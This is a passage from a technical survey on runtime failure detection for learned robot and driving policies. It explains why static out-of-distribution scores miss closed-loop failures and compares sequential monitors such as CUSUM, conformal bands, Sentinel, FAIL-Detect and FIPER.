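With r = 1, the deviation grows by 0.01 per step. If the edge of the lane is at 0.8, the car crosses it at step 80, even though every input up to that point lies within the training range and the network's error has not grown.

The example works only because the recordings include deviations beyond the edge of the lane. If the recorded deviations had stopped at 0.5, the detector would have raised an alarm at step 51, 29 steps before the failure. How often runs fail on familiar inputs therefore depends on how much the failure states overlap with the training data.

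The overlap can be large when failure means doing nothing. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that some driving networks stop the car and never move it again, which researchers call the inertia problem. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) traces this to a spurious correlation in the training data between low speed and no acceleration. The network learns that a slow car should not accelerate, so once the car has stopped, it tends to stay stopped. Being stationary is common in driving data, so a detector of unusual inputs has little to detect. In the 2019 tests, inertia ended a larger share of runs when the networks had more training data, the opposite of what one would expect if a shortage of data were the cause.

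Robots can also fail while acting confidently. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) gives the example of a robot that puts an object in the wrong place. Its actions are consistent from one moment to the next, so a check for erratic behaviour misses the failure. A monitor has to observe the robot for longer to detect that it is making no progress on its task.

### Harmless surprises and costly errors

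For the second and third claims, Sinha and colleagues compare two missed detections by a delivery drone. If the drone misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, a collision is unlikely. If it misses a nearby tree, it may crash, and at high speed one missed image can be enough to cause the crash. An OOD detector could easily give the bird the higher score, because trees are common in the training data.

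Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measured how closely unfamiliarity and harm go together. Their score compares a VLA's internal features for an input with those from its training demonstrations, and rises when the demonstrations cover the input less well. They altered the starting conditions of ten simulated household tasks, for instance by dimming the light, moving a camera or rewording the instruction, and compared how easily the score detected each change with how far the success rate fell. The rank correlation was 0.75 to 0.79 for two versions of their score and a two-network ensemble, so unfamiliarity was a fairly good guide to harm.

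The correlation had large exceptions. Among the changes that the score detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points, while others made the robot fail every time. Some changes to the scene were harder to detect but reduced success by about 40 points. Mild image noise was fairly easy to detect from the wrist camera's features (AUROC 0.82) but caused no observed loss of success. Stopping the robot at every unfamiliar input would therefore interrupt many runs that were going to succeed. The correlation also depends on which changes the researchers chose to test.

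Even an exact measure of the network's error would not separate good runs from bad ones. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) marked every state of the taxiing aircraft in which the network's estimation error exceeded a threshold. They compared these with the states from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway. The two sets did not match, and doubling the threshold did not help. The aircraft stayed on the runway despite large errors in one region, while small errors in another still led to a failure.

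An ensemble of five networks did not solve the problem. In some states its members agreed on wrong estimates, so the ensemble gave no warning. Near the middle of the range, they disagreed even though the aircraft was safe.

Some of a robot's choices have no effect on the outcome. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) point out that it makes no difference whether a robot's gripper is open or closed while the arm moves without grasping anything. If the human demonstrators opened and closed it at random, a network that copies them will be highly uncertain about the gripper. That uncertainty accurately describes the demonstrations but has no bearing on whether the robot succeeds.

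### Alarms that come too late

Now let r = 1.05, and let the run fail at a deviation of 2, well outside the training range. The deviation passes 1 at step 37, and the detector raises an alarm. The run fails at step 50, which leaves 13 steps to act.

Whether that is enough depends on the fallback. Suppose a backup controller takes over from the network and can push the car back by at most 0.05 per step. At step 37 the deviation is 1.016, and without correction it grows by 5% per step, or 0.051. This is slightly more than the controller can correct, so the alarm only delays the failure. One step earlier the deviation was 0.958, and the controller could have brought the car back. A controller that pushed twice as hard could still bring it back at step 49.

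A lower threshold would give an earlier alarm, but every step of a run is another chance for a false one. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs. If these false alarms occur independently, 92% of 50-step runs will contain at least one. If they all fall in the same runs, for example because one run in twenty is in unusual light, only 5% of runs are affected. The false alarm rate per input is the same in both cases.

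In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) judged each step by its own score on five robot tasks. This flagged most of the successful runs as failures, and it raised alarms on failing runs only slightly earlier than summing scores over several steps did.

### Calibrated steps without a calibrated run

Confidence estimates run into the same difficulty, as Lin and colleagues show. Let Yₜ be 1 if step t succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Y be 1 if the whole run succeeds. The confidence cₜ in a step is calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

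Pr(Yₜ = 1 | cₜ = p) = p

An estimate R̂ of the run's chance of success is calibrated if, at each step separately and for every value r that it takes there,

Pr(Y = 1 | R̂ = r) = r

When a run succeeds only if all its steps do, multiplying the step confidences can give the wrong probability of success, even if each confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps and one fair coin. In one version, both steps succeed on heads and both fail on tails. In the other, step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in both versions, so the calibrated confidence is 1/2 at every step and the product is 1/4. But the run succeeds half the time in the first version and never in the second.

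For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

Pr(Y₁ = 1 and Y₂ = 1) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the coin example, the second term is +1/4 or −1/4. Its possible range is narrower when the steps are few and reliable. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed in between 80% and 90% of runs, so the product, 81%, is off by at most 9 percentage points.

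If each of 50 steps succeeds in 98% of runs, the product of the success rates is 36%, but the share of runs that succeed depends on how the failures are distributed across runs. If 2% of runs fail at every step and the others at none, 98% of runs succeed. If every run has exactly one failed step, equally likely to be any of the 50, no run succeeds. A constant confidence of 98% is calibrated at every step in both cases.

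There is a product that always gives the right answer:

Pr(Y = 1) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) ⋯ (1 − λ_T)

Here λₜ is the chance that step t fails given that every earlier step succeeded. In the first 50-step case, λ₁ is 0.02 and all the later values are zero, because a run that passes the first step passes them all. In the second case, λₜ climbs from 0.02 at the first step to 1 at the last. The success rates of the individual steps do not show this difference.

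Lin and colleagues also worked out how far the two products can diverge. Let Rₖ₋₁ be the chance that the first k − 1 steps all succeed, and let ρₖ be the correlation between that event and the success of step k. Then the conditional success rate qₖ = 1 − λₖ differs from the ordinary rate pₖ by

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

The error of the ordinary product is at most the sum of the absolute values of these gaps. With pₖ = 0.98 and ρₖ = 0.1, the gap is 0.005 when Rₖ₋₁ is 0.9 and 0.019 when it is 0.36, so the same weak dependence has a larger effect later in the run. In a representative 20-step case, the bound exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13, which makes it useless.

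If success at one step makes success at later steps more likely, multiplying the steps' success rates gives too low a probability that the whole trajectory succeeds. This dependence therefore cannot explain why a product of reported confidences is far too high. The confidences themselves may be the cause, since even calibrated ones match the steps' success rates only on average.

Errors can depend on one another because the inputs are correlated. The car's network, for example, misreads 5% of all frames but half of the rainy ones. Sinha and colleagues ask how many missed detections in a row will cause a failure. Suppose the answer is ten. If misreadings were independent and equally likely on every trip, the chance of misreading all ten frames in a given sequence would be about one in ten trillion. On a rainy trip it is one in 1,024, even if the misreadings on that trip are independent of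 one another. A rainy trip of 1,000 frames has a nearly 40% chance of containing ten misreadings in a row. Errors can also depend on one another because a system acts on its own earlier outputs, which Lin and colleagues have measured in language-model agents.

All these products assume that one failed step ruins the run. When a system can recover, as the car does with r = 0.9, even a complete list of failed steps does not determine how the run ends. Averaging the step scores does not solve the problem either. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that averaged scores predicted the outcomes of agents' runs with AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.69.

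### When one input is enough

None of this proves that a single input cannot reveal how a run will end. If an observation o shows the full state of the world, and the policy uses only the current observation, then the chance of failure depends on that observation alone:

v(o) = Pr(the run fails later | the current observation is o)

If the run has a time limit, v also depends on the time left. For the car with r = 1.05, v is 1 even at the centre of the lane, because the network's error will start the drift and the loop will amplify it. A score fitted to this car's runs could therefore raise an alarm on the most ordinary input possible, at step 0, 50 steps before the failure.

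Gupta and colleagues call an image of the runway dangerous if the aircraft will leave the runway from the state in which the camera took it. This definition works because the aircraft taxis at a constant speed and the image shows its position and heading. A classifier trained on these labels caught between 90% and 97% of the dangerous images in each test, although the tests used a new time of day or new airports. Most of its mistakes were near the boundary between safe and dangerous states, where almost identical images can have different outcomes.

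Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give a more general version of the objection. They score a prediction f, made partway through a run, by its squared distance from the outcome, (f − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose that 70% of runs with a certain history go on to succeed. Predicting 0.7 for all of them gives an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for predicting 0.5 and 0.30 for predicting 1. The prediction with the lowest average score is always the chance of success given the history so far. In reinforcement learning, this is the policy's value function if the reward is Y.

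They use the whole history because a single observation is often incomplete. For example, one camera frame does not usually show how fast a car is moving. But they found that a VLA's single-step action probabilities, which earlier research had judged insufficient for predicting success, gave competitive predictions once they fitted a model of those probabilities to the outcomes of runs. The choice of what to fit a score to can therefore matter more than the source of its inputs.

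Chance limits how accurate any early prediction can be. Keller and colleagues ran the same policy several times from each starting condition. After ten rounds of adding training demonstrations, 44% of the variation in success came from differences between runs with the same starting condition. Even a perfect prediction from the first observation would leave that part unexplained. Within a single task, their scores and the ensembles' scores separated failures from successes with AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.61.

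### Counting a step as successful while success is still possible

The coin example also depends on what counts as a successful step. In the original version, a step succeeds if it meets its own local goal. Lin and colleagues also consider counting a step as successful if the run can still succeed afterwards. Under this definition, the run's outcome equals the product of the step outcomes. Since step 1 needs heads and step 2 needs tails, no run can succeed, so step 1 always fails. A confidence of 1/2 in step 1 is therefore miscalibrated, and the example is no longer a counterexample.

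Nobody can determine these new labels just by observing each step as it happens. For the car with r = 1.05 on a run of at least 50 steps, success is impossible from the start if no fallback is available, so the first step counts as a failure even though the car has barely left the centre. If the backup controller that pushes by 0.05 is available, success remains possible up to step 36. To label a step, the engineer has to know how the loop will respond and which fallbacks are available, but anyone who knew that could already predict the outcome of the run. Lin and colleagues describe this as a choice between labels that are easy to observe and labels that combine correctly.

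### Drift that becomes visible

A more practical objection is that failing runs usually start to look unusual. As errors compound, the policy drifts away from the demonstrations, and OOD scores should rise.

Römer and colleagues found evidence for this. Their monitor, FIPER, adds up two scores over recent steps, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertainty about the next actions, and raises an alarm only when both totals are high. Across five tasks, it caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. Most failing runs therefore had high totals for both scores at the same time. Both scores were also higher, on average, in runs that failed under normal conditions than in runs that succeeded under deliberately altered conditions. This suggests that most failures are unlike that of the car that crosses the edge of its lane without a single unfamiliar input.

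Part of the 91% may be due to how long the runs lasted. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *EgoOddball* that in such tests a successful run often ends as soon as the robot finishes, whereas a failed one continues to the time limit. Failed runs therefore give a monitor more chances to raise an alarm. To measure the effect, they replaced the monitor with a clock that uses no sensors and raises an alarm after a certain number of steps.

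The clock's balanced accuracy was higher than FIPER's or within 0.05 of it on four of the five tasks. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the clock reached 0.971 and FIPER 0.712, mainly because FIPER flagged more than half of the successful runs. In a separate experiment with 816 new runs of another policy, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

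The clock usually raises its alarm late, and it never did significantly better than FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms. To remove the effect of run length, Li and colleagues compared only runs that were still going at a fixed step, where a clock gives every run the same score. At a quarter of the maximum length, FIPER was better than chance on tasks that involved sorting and stacking blocks, with balanced accuracies of 0.547 and 0.601. On the task with the T-shaped block, it was no better than chance at any step they checked. Drift can therefore show up early, but in these tests the signal was weak and absent from some tasks.

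### The claim that survives

Suppose two cars use the same network and are both 0.5 from the centre of their lanes. One has r = 0.9, and its deviation will shrink towards 0.1. The other has worn steering and r = 1.05, and its deviation will exceed 2 within 24 steps. Their cameras record the same image, and the network computes the same features and makes the same error in both cars. Any score calculated only from the image, the network and its training data is therefore the same for both, but one run succeeds and the other fails.

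A score fitted only to static data does not determine how a run will end, whether it measures how unfamiliar an input is or how uncertain the network's output is. No fixed formula for combining the scores can solve this in general, because the two versions of the coin example have identical confidences at every step but different success rates.

The claim does not apply to scores fitted to the outcomes of a system's own runs, even if they use one input at a time. Static scores can still be evidence, since unfamiliar inputs tended to go with lower success in the tests by Keller and colleagues. The strength of that evidence depends on the loop, so engineers have to measure it on complete runs, and again if the policy, the machine or the fallback changes.

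The two cars also become easier to tell apart with time. After five more steps their deviations are 0.34 and 0.69, and a monitor that compares successive inputs could detect that the first deviation is shrinking and the second is growing.

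## Monitors that accumulate evidence without examples of failure

If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs, and these errors are independent, 99.4% of 100-step runs will contain at least one false alarm. To keep false alarms to 5% of runs, engineers have to lower the per-step rate to about 0.05%.

Such a strict threshold misses small, persistent faults. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve and a fault raises their average by one standard deviation, a threshold that flags 0.05% of ordinary scores, set 3.3 standard deviations above their average, flags only about 1% of the faulty ones. But the average of 25 independent scores has a fifth of the standard deviation of a single score, so the same fault shifts that average by five of its own standard deviations. A monitor that combines scores over time can therefore detect faults too small to detect reliably from a single score.

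Engineers also seldom have examples of every failure a monitor should catch. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows one policy failing in six ways at the simple task of putting a square nut on a peg, for instance by dropping the nut or leaving it tilted. Collecting enough failures of each kind takes a lot of robot time and can be dangerous. Several methods instead learn only from ordinary data or successful runs.

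### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence that a stream of scores has changed. Let f be the probability density of the scores in ordinary operation and g their density after a fault. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the recursion as

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[g(eₜ)/f(eₜ)]), with S₀ = 0

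where eₜ is the score at step t. The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold b. A score that is more probable after a fault increases the total, and a score that is less probable reduces it. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long ordinary stretch does not build up a credit that would hide a later fault.

Suppose that ordinary scores follow N(0, 1) and faulty ones N(1, 1). The logarithm then equals eₜ − 0.5. In the following run, the fault begins at step 5 and b is 3:

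| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score eₜ | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| eₜ − 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total Sₜ | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

The alarm comes at step 9, on the fifth faulty score, although no single score came close to 3.3.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. In this example, raising b from 3 to 5 increases the average time to a false alarm from about 120 steps to about 930, while the average delay grows only from about 6 steps to 10. At b = 5, about one in ten ordinary 100-step runs would still contain a false alarm. Reducing that to one in twenty requires a threshold of about 5.7, which raises the average delay to about 12 steps.

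If f and g are known and do not change over time, no other test has a shorter worst-case delay for the same average time to a false alarm. But engineers rarely know g, so Guo and Su suggest approximating it from a rough mean and variance, or using a copy of f shifted upwards by the smallest change worth detecting. The figures above also assume independent scores. If ordinary scores stay high for several steps, they push up the total and cause more false alarms.

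### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale replaces the two densities with ranks, so it needs no model of the scores. It works like a gambler who bets that the scores have changed:

1. Compute pₜ, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. A small random adjustment makes pₜ uniform between 0 and 1 when nothing has changed.
2. Multiply the gambler's capital, which starts at 1, by a payoff that is large when pₜ is small and averages 1 for uniform pₜ. One such payoff is 1/(2√pₜ).
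3. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α.

If pₜ takes the values 0.04, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.09, the capital grows from 1 to 2.5, 12.5, 15.6 and 26.0. With α = 5%, the monitor raises the alarm at the fourth score, when the capital passes 20.

The guarantee holds for a run of any length. If the scores are exchangeable, the bets are fair, and a gambler who starts with 1 and never goes into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. But the gambler usually loses money while nothing is wrong. After 100 ordinary steps, the capital in this example is typically a few billionths, so a later fault would take a long time to raise an alarm. Engineers can restart the bets, as CUSUM does when its total returns to zero, but they then get a bound on the average time to a false alarm instead of a bound on the chance of one during the whole run.

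Exchangeability, the assumption that scores are equally likely to occur in any order, is a bigger problem for robots. A robot's scores may be low while its arm reaches for an object and high while it grasps, even in successful runs. A conformal martingale tests for exchangeability, so it can raise an alarm at that change even when the robot is succeeding.

### Time-varying conformal bands

A conformal band avoids this problem by treating each run as one example. It extends split conformal prediction from single scores to whole curves. Römer and colleagues describe the procedure:

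1. Collect successful runs and split them into two groups.
2. Use one group to compute μ(t), the average score at each step t.
3. For each run i in the other group, find its largest excess over that average, Rᵢ = maxₜ [ηᵢ(t) − μ(t)]/s(t). Here ηᵢ(t) is the run's score at step t, and s(t) lets the band be wider at some steps than at others.
4. Use the values of Rᵢ to set q as in split conformal prediction, with δ as the allowed false alarm rate.
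5. Raise an alarm at step t if the score of a new run exceeds μ(t) + q·s(t).

A new successful run stays below the threshold at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, but the new run must be exchangeable with the calibration runs. With n calibration runs, the method cannot guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of 5% requires at least 19 calibration runs.

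Suppose the average score is 1 while the arm reaches and 5 while it grasps, and q·s(t) is 2 throughout. The band's threshold is then 3 during the reach and 7 during the grasp. A constant threshold would have to be about 7 to avoid false alarms during the grasp, so it would miss a score of 4 during the reach, which the band catches. But if the arm grasps the object only on the second attempt, the high scores come later than usual, and the band may raise a false alarm on a run that ends well.

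Calibrating on runs can also reveal a problem that lies within the range of the training data. Suppose the calibration runs come from the car with r = 0.9, which never deviates from the centre of the lane by more than 0.1. A monitor that uses this deviation as its score can set its threshold at 0.1. If the steering then wears until r = 1, the monitor raises an alarm at step 11, well before the car crosses the edge of the lane at step 80. The detector based on the training recordings gave no warning before step 80.

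As with single inputs, the guarantee limits only false alarms, and only in conditions like those of the calibration runs.

### Prediction errors in traffic

Self-driving cars use trajectory predictors, networks that forecast where nearby vehicles will go. The car can later compare each forecast with the path the other vehicle took, which gives a stream of prediction errors for a sequential test.

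Guo and Su found that these errors have two modes, a low one for simple traffic and a high one for complicated situations. They tested two predictors on three traffic datasets, and the high mode's share ranged from 5.9% for one predictor on highways to 42.3% for the other on city streets. A single threshold works poorly for both modes, since errors that are normal at a busy junction may indicate a fault on an empty highway.

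Mode-Aware CUSUM estimates the current mode from the latest error and adapts the threshold to the recent spread of errors in that mode. It detected changes faster, with fewer false alarms, than versions without modes. However, the mode estimate depends only on the error, so the monitor may initially classify a fault as a switch to heavy traffic.

The later method, in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), also accounts for how often the modes alternate by using pairs of successive errors. For example, the sequences "low, low, low, high, high, high" and "low, high, low, high, low, high" contain the same errors but different successive pairs.

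The monitor collects these pairs in blocks and compares each block with pairs from the training data. It measures the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy D, which uses a function k(x, y) that is large when two points are close together:

D² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 · average of k(x, y)

Here x and x′ come from the current block, and y and y′ from the training data. D is close to zero when the two distributions match. A CUSUM recursion then adds up the differences:

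Wⱼ = max(0, Wⱼ₋₁ + Dⱼ − ζ)

where j numbers the blocks. The offset ζ cancels ordinary variation. This version needs no model of the faulty errors, but ζ must be smaller than the discrepancy that the fault causes, which engineers may not know in advance.

The table compares AUROCs for the better of two methods that score single frames with those for three sequential tests:

| Method | Highway | Mixed urban | Dense urban |
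|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-frame method | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| CUSUM with one bell curve | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Blocks of error pairs | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The method based on error pairs had an FPR@95 of 24–39%, compared with 57–73% for the single-frame method. Combining errors over time clearly helped, but the tests used recorded traffic, so the results are weak evidence about closed-loop failure. The monitor also needs the true paths to compute errors, so it can't know the full error of a three-second prediction until three seconds later, when the car may already have acted on it.

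### Sentinel and the agreement between plans

Robot monitors can check a policy's planned actions for signs of failure. Sentinel, the monitor from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, works with policies that predict a chunk of actions and carry out only part of it before predicting again. If each chunk has 16 actions and the robot carries out eight, successive chunks overlap for eight steps. When the policy works well, the two chunks should have similar actions for those steps.

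Many policies are generative, meaning they draw each plan at random from a distribution, so comparing two individual plans would be misleading. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, one sample may go left and the next right without anything being wrong. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of plans from each observation and measures the distance between the two batches, for example with the maximum mean discrepancy. The distance is large if most plans went left a moment ago and most now go right.

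Sentinel adds up these distances from the start of the run:

ηₜ = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

where t counts successive comparisons. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs. Because distances are never negative, the total is highest at the end, so this threshold limits false alarms over the entire run.

In one simulated task, two mobile robots close a box together. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of altered sizes. Over both sets, the consistency score caught 99% of failures and flagged 6% of successful runs. Three detectors that compared the robots' observations with familiar ones flagged every successful run with an altered box. The consistency score did not, because the policy's plans remained steady when it could handle the new box.

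In tests designed to produce steady but wrong plans, the consistency score caught only 44% of failures. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two components caught 93% of these failures, but the false alarm rate rose by 7%. GPT-4o, one of the models used for the video check, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which may be acceptable when a robot has stalled but is too slow when it is about to hit something.

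On a real robot that pushes a chair under a table, the consistency score caught eight of ten failures and the video model caught nine. Together they caught all ten and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The researchers calibrated the consistency score on only ten successful runs, too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

A total kept from the start of a run grows even when nothing is wrong, like the clock that Li, Fan and colleagues tested. Römer and colleagues found that totals over the whole run worked much better on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones.

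Xu and colleagues found that Sentinel's consistency score could be very slow to raise an alarm. On the task with the nut, successful runs averaged 151 steps, but the average alarm came at step 352. When they replaced the constant threshold with a time-varying band, the average alarm came at step 119. The band gave earlier alarms on all four simulated tasks but was less accurate on some.

### FAIL-Detect

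FAIL-Detect, the monitor that Xu and colleagues propose, does not add up scores. It scores each step separately and uses a conformal band to limit false alarms over the whole run. The researchers compared several scores, and the most reliable was a new one called logpZO, which measures how unfamiliar an observation is:

1. Train a network v on observations from successful demonstrations. It learns how to change an observation O, a list of image features and joint positions, into random noise from a standard Gaussian.
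2. For a new observation, compute the noise estimate Z = O + v(O).
3. Use ‖Z‖² as the score.

A familiar observation should give a Z about as long as expected for Gaussian noise, while an unfamiliar one may give a longer Z. This length is similar to the likelihood score of a normalizing flow, but it leaves out the term for how much the flow stretches space, which is hard to estimate for long lists. On the nut task, each score took 0.04 seconds to compute, while Sentinel's consistency score, which compared 256 sampled plans, took 1.45 seconds.

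The simulated tests covered four tasks, such as passing a hammer from one arm to another. In half of the tests, a camera moved up by 10 centimetres during the run, as if someone had bumped it. Among nine scores compared on two measures of accuracy, the new score ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons, and random network distillation (RND) did so in ten. The best balanced accuracy among the candidates averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These averages are optimistic, because an engineer would have to choose a score before seeing the results.

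Alarms often coincided with visible events. On the nut task, for example, the score rose sharply when the nut slipped out of the gripper. Such alarms are easy to interpret, but the monitor was detecting a failure already under way, not predicting it.

Results were worse when real robots started in unfamiliar conditions. In one test, a robot had to fold a crumpled towel next to a blue spatula it had never seen. In another, it had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training on white and grey ones. When the band was calibrated only on familiar starts, most scores became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues also tried bands based on successful runs in the new conditions. Collecting such runs is practical only when engineers know in advance what will change.

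### FIPER

FIPER requires two warnings, one from RND applied to the features that the policy computes from its camera images, and one from the entropy of the policy's plans.

To compute the entropy, FIPER samples a batch of plans and divides the space around the robot into cells. For each future step, it counts how many plans put the gripper in each cell and computes

E = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of plans in cell c. It then adds up E over the steps of the chunk. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, E is 1 bit, however far apart the two paths are. If the plans spread evenly over eight cells, E is 3 bits. Variance would be a worse measure, because two clear options far apart can have a higher variance than a confused spread of plans close together.

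Because FIPER counts only recent steps, a long run does not automatically produce a high total. The choice of rule and threshold has a large effect on the results. These are averages over five tasks, with the alarm time as a share of the maximum run length:

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both warnings | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
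| Both warnings | Constant conformal | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both warnings | Separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either warning | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either warning | Constant conformal | 93% | 57% | 20% |

When FIPER required both warnings, a separate threshold for each step caught the most failures, but it does not guarantee a false alarm rate for the whole run. With both warnings and a conformal threshold, the guaranteed false alarm rate would have averaged at most 5.5%, because the researchers averaged their results over target rates from 1% to 10%. The observed rates were 13% and 16%. Römer and colleagues attribute the difference to the altered conditions in many of the tests. They also trained RND on the runs they used for calibration, which, strictly speaking, breaks the conditions of the guarantee.

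The researchers chose the window length and the type of threshold by comparing results on the same five tasks. They did this for the competing methods too, so the comparison is fair, but all the methods may do worse on a new task.

One of the real-world tasks shows why a monitor should keep running after the start. A robot had to fold a rope into a pretzel shape. In some runs, the researchers first twisted the rope around its own axis, which changed how it bent. The first camera image did not show this, and the problem appeared only when the robot put down one end of the rope and the rope sprang back. FIPER caught all the failures on this task but flagged 30% of the successful runs.

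### Perturbing the weights of a VLA

Training and storing an ensemble of large VLAs is expensive. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead create altered copies of one finished network by adding small random changes to its weights. For a weight matrix W with d inputs, one altered copy is

W′ = W + (σ/√d) ABᵀ

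where A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers and σ sets the size of the change. With the 64 columns that they used, changing a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights takes about 260,000 random numbers instead of 4.2 million.

The monitor runs the original network and four altered copies on every observation, but only the original controls the robot. All five start from the same random noise, so any differences between their plans come from the weights. The monitor averages the variance of their predicted actions over the chunk, then averages the last five of these values to get the score. Small changes in the weights should barely affect the predicted actions where the training data clearly determined the right action, but may affect them a lot elsewhere. The threshold comes from the highest scores of 50 successful runs.

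Lee and Har tested the method on π0.5 in 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, changed surroundings or objects of a different appearance. These are averages over 12 sets of tasks:

| Score | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from clusters of familiar features | 0.625 | 0.568 |
| RND | 0.736 | 0.630 |
| Entropy of sampled plans, as in FIPER | 0.843 | 0.706 |
| Variance of sampled plans | 0.814 | 0.712 |
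| Perturbed weights | 0.866 | 0.760 |

In all 12 sets, perturbing the weights gave a higher AUROC than measuring the variance of plans from the unchanged network. It did better than entropy in six sets and worse in the other six. On average, the perturbation method raised its alarms a little more than halfway through the failed runs it detected.

The method needs no training, but it does need a suitable value of σ. Lee and Har used 0.6 in simulation, but on a real robot that puts a cup in a box, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced AUROC from 0.75 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. They chose σ for the real robot by comparing 20 successful and 10 failed runs, so they still needed examples of failure to set up the monitor.

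### What the accumulated scores predict and miss

Some of the best results came from scores that judge each input without using earlier ones. The box-closing tests also included the policy's denoising loss, which measures how well the network can remove noise added to one of its own plans. Summed over the run, this score caught every failure and flagged 9% of successful runs, close to the result for Sentinel's consistency score. On the real robot with the cup, RND reached an AUROC of 0.948 when a black cup replaced the green one used in training, compared with 0.862 for perturbed weights. When Römer and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect's flow score on the chair task, it caught every failure and flagged 17% of successful runs.

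These results contradict the strong form of the closed-loop argument, that scores for single inputs cannot predict how a run will end. They are compatible with the weaker claim that a score based only on static data does not determine the outcome. In all these tests, the threshold came from successful runs of the same policy in the same loop.

The same scores did badly on other tasks. The flow score that worked on the chair task caught only 17% of failures when the robot had to push a T-shaped block. Lee and Har found that RND's AUROC ranged from 0.542 to 0.968 in their tests. They suggest that RND did well with the cup because the robot had only one task in a fairly constrained setting, so anything unfamiliar was likely to cause trouble.

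Run length may explain part of the success. The denoising loss was a total over the whole run, and Lee and Har computed AUROC from each run's highest score. Totals and highest scores both tend to be higher in longer runs. Neither test included a baseline that used only elapsed time.

The hardest cases in simulation were tasks in which the researchers had moved the objects the robot had to handle. On one set of these tasks, the policy failed in 79% of runs. The perturbation method had an AUROC of 0.640 and a balanced accuracy of 0.613, while the other four scores had balanced accuracies between 0.495 and 0.509, no better than guessing. Lee and Har note that VLAs sometimes ignore their instructions and confidently repeat memorised movements. If a robot confidently reaches for the place where an object used to be, its plans may agree with one another and change little when the weights change,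 so a monitor that measures disagreement has little to detect.

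## Monitors trained on what happens later in the run

A monitor built only from successful runs gets little warning when a robot confidently reaches for the place where an object used to be. If engineers have recordings of such mistakes and know how the runs ended, they can train a monitor to recognise what came before. They label each input with the outcome of its run, rather than with how unusual the input is or whether the network's output was wrong.

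### Backward reachable tubes

For some systems, engineers can compute these labels. A backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which a system, following its usual policy, enters the failure set within a given time. If ζ(x, τ) is the state that the system reaches at time τ after starting from x, O is the failure set and T is the time limit, then

tube = {x : ζ(x, τ) is in O for some τ from 0 to T}

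For the car with r = 1.05, a starting deviation of x grows to 2.65x + 0.33 in 20 steps. If the run fails at a deviation of 2, the 20-step tube contains every deviation of 0.63 or more. With r = 0.9, deviations that large shrink, so the tube contains only the failure states. A deviation of 1 is therefore in the tube for r = 1.05 but not in the tube for r = 0.9, although the camera image is the same.

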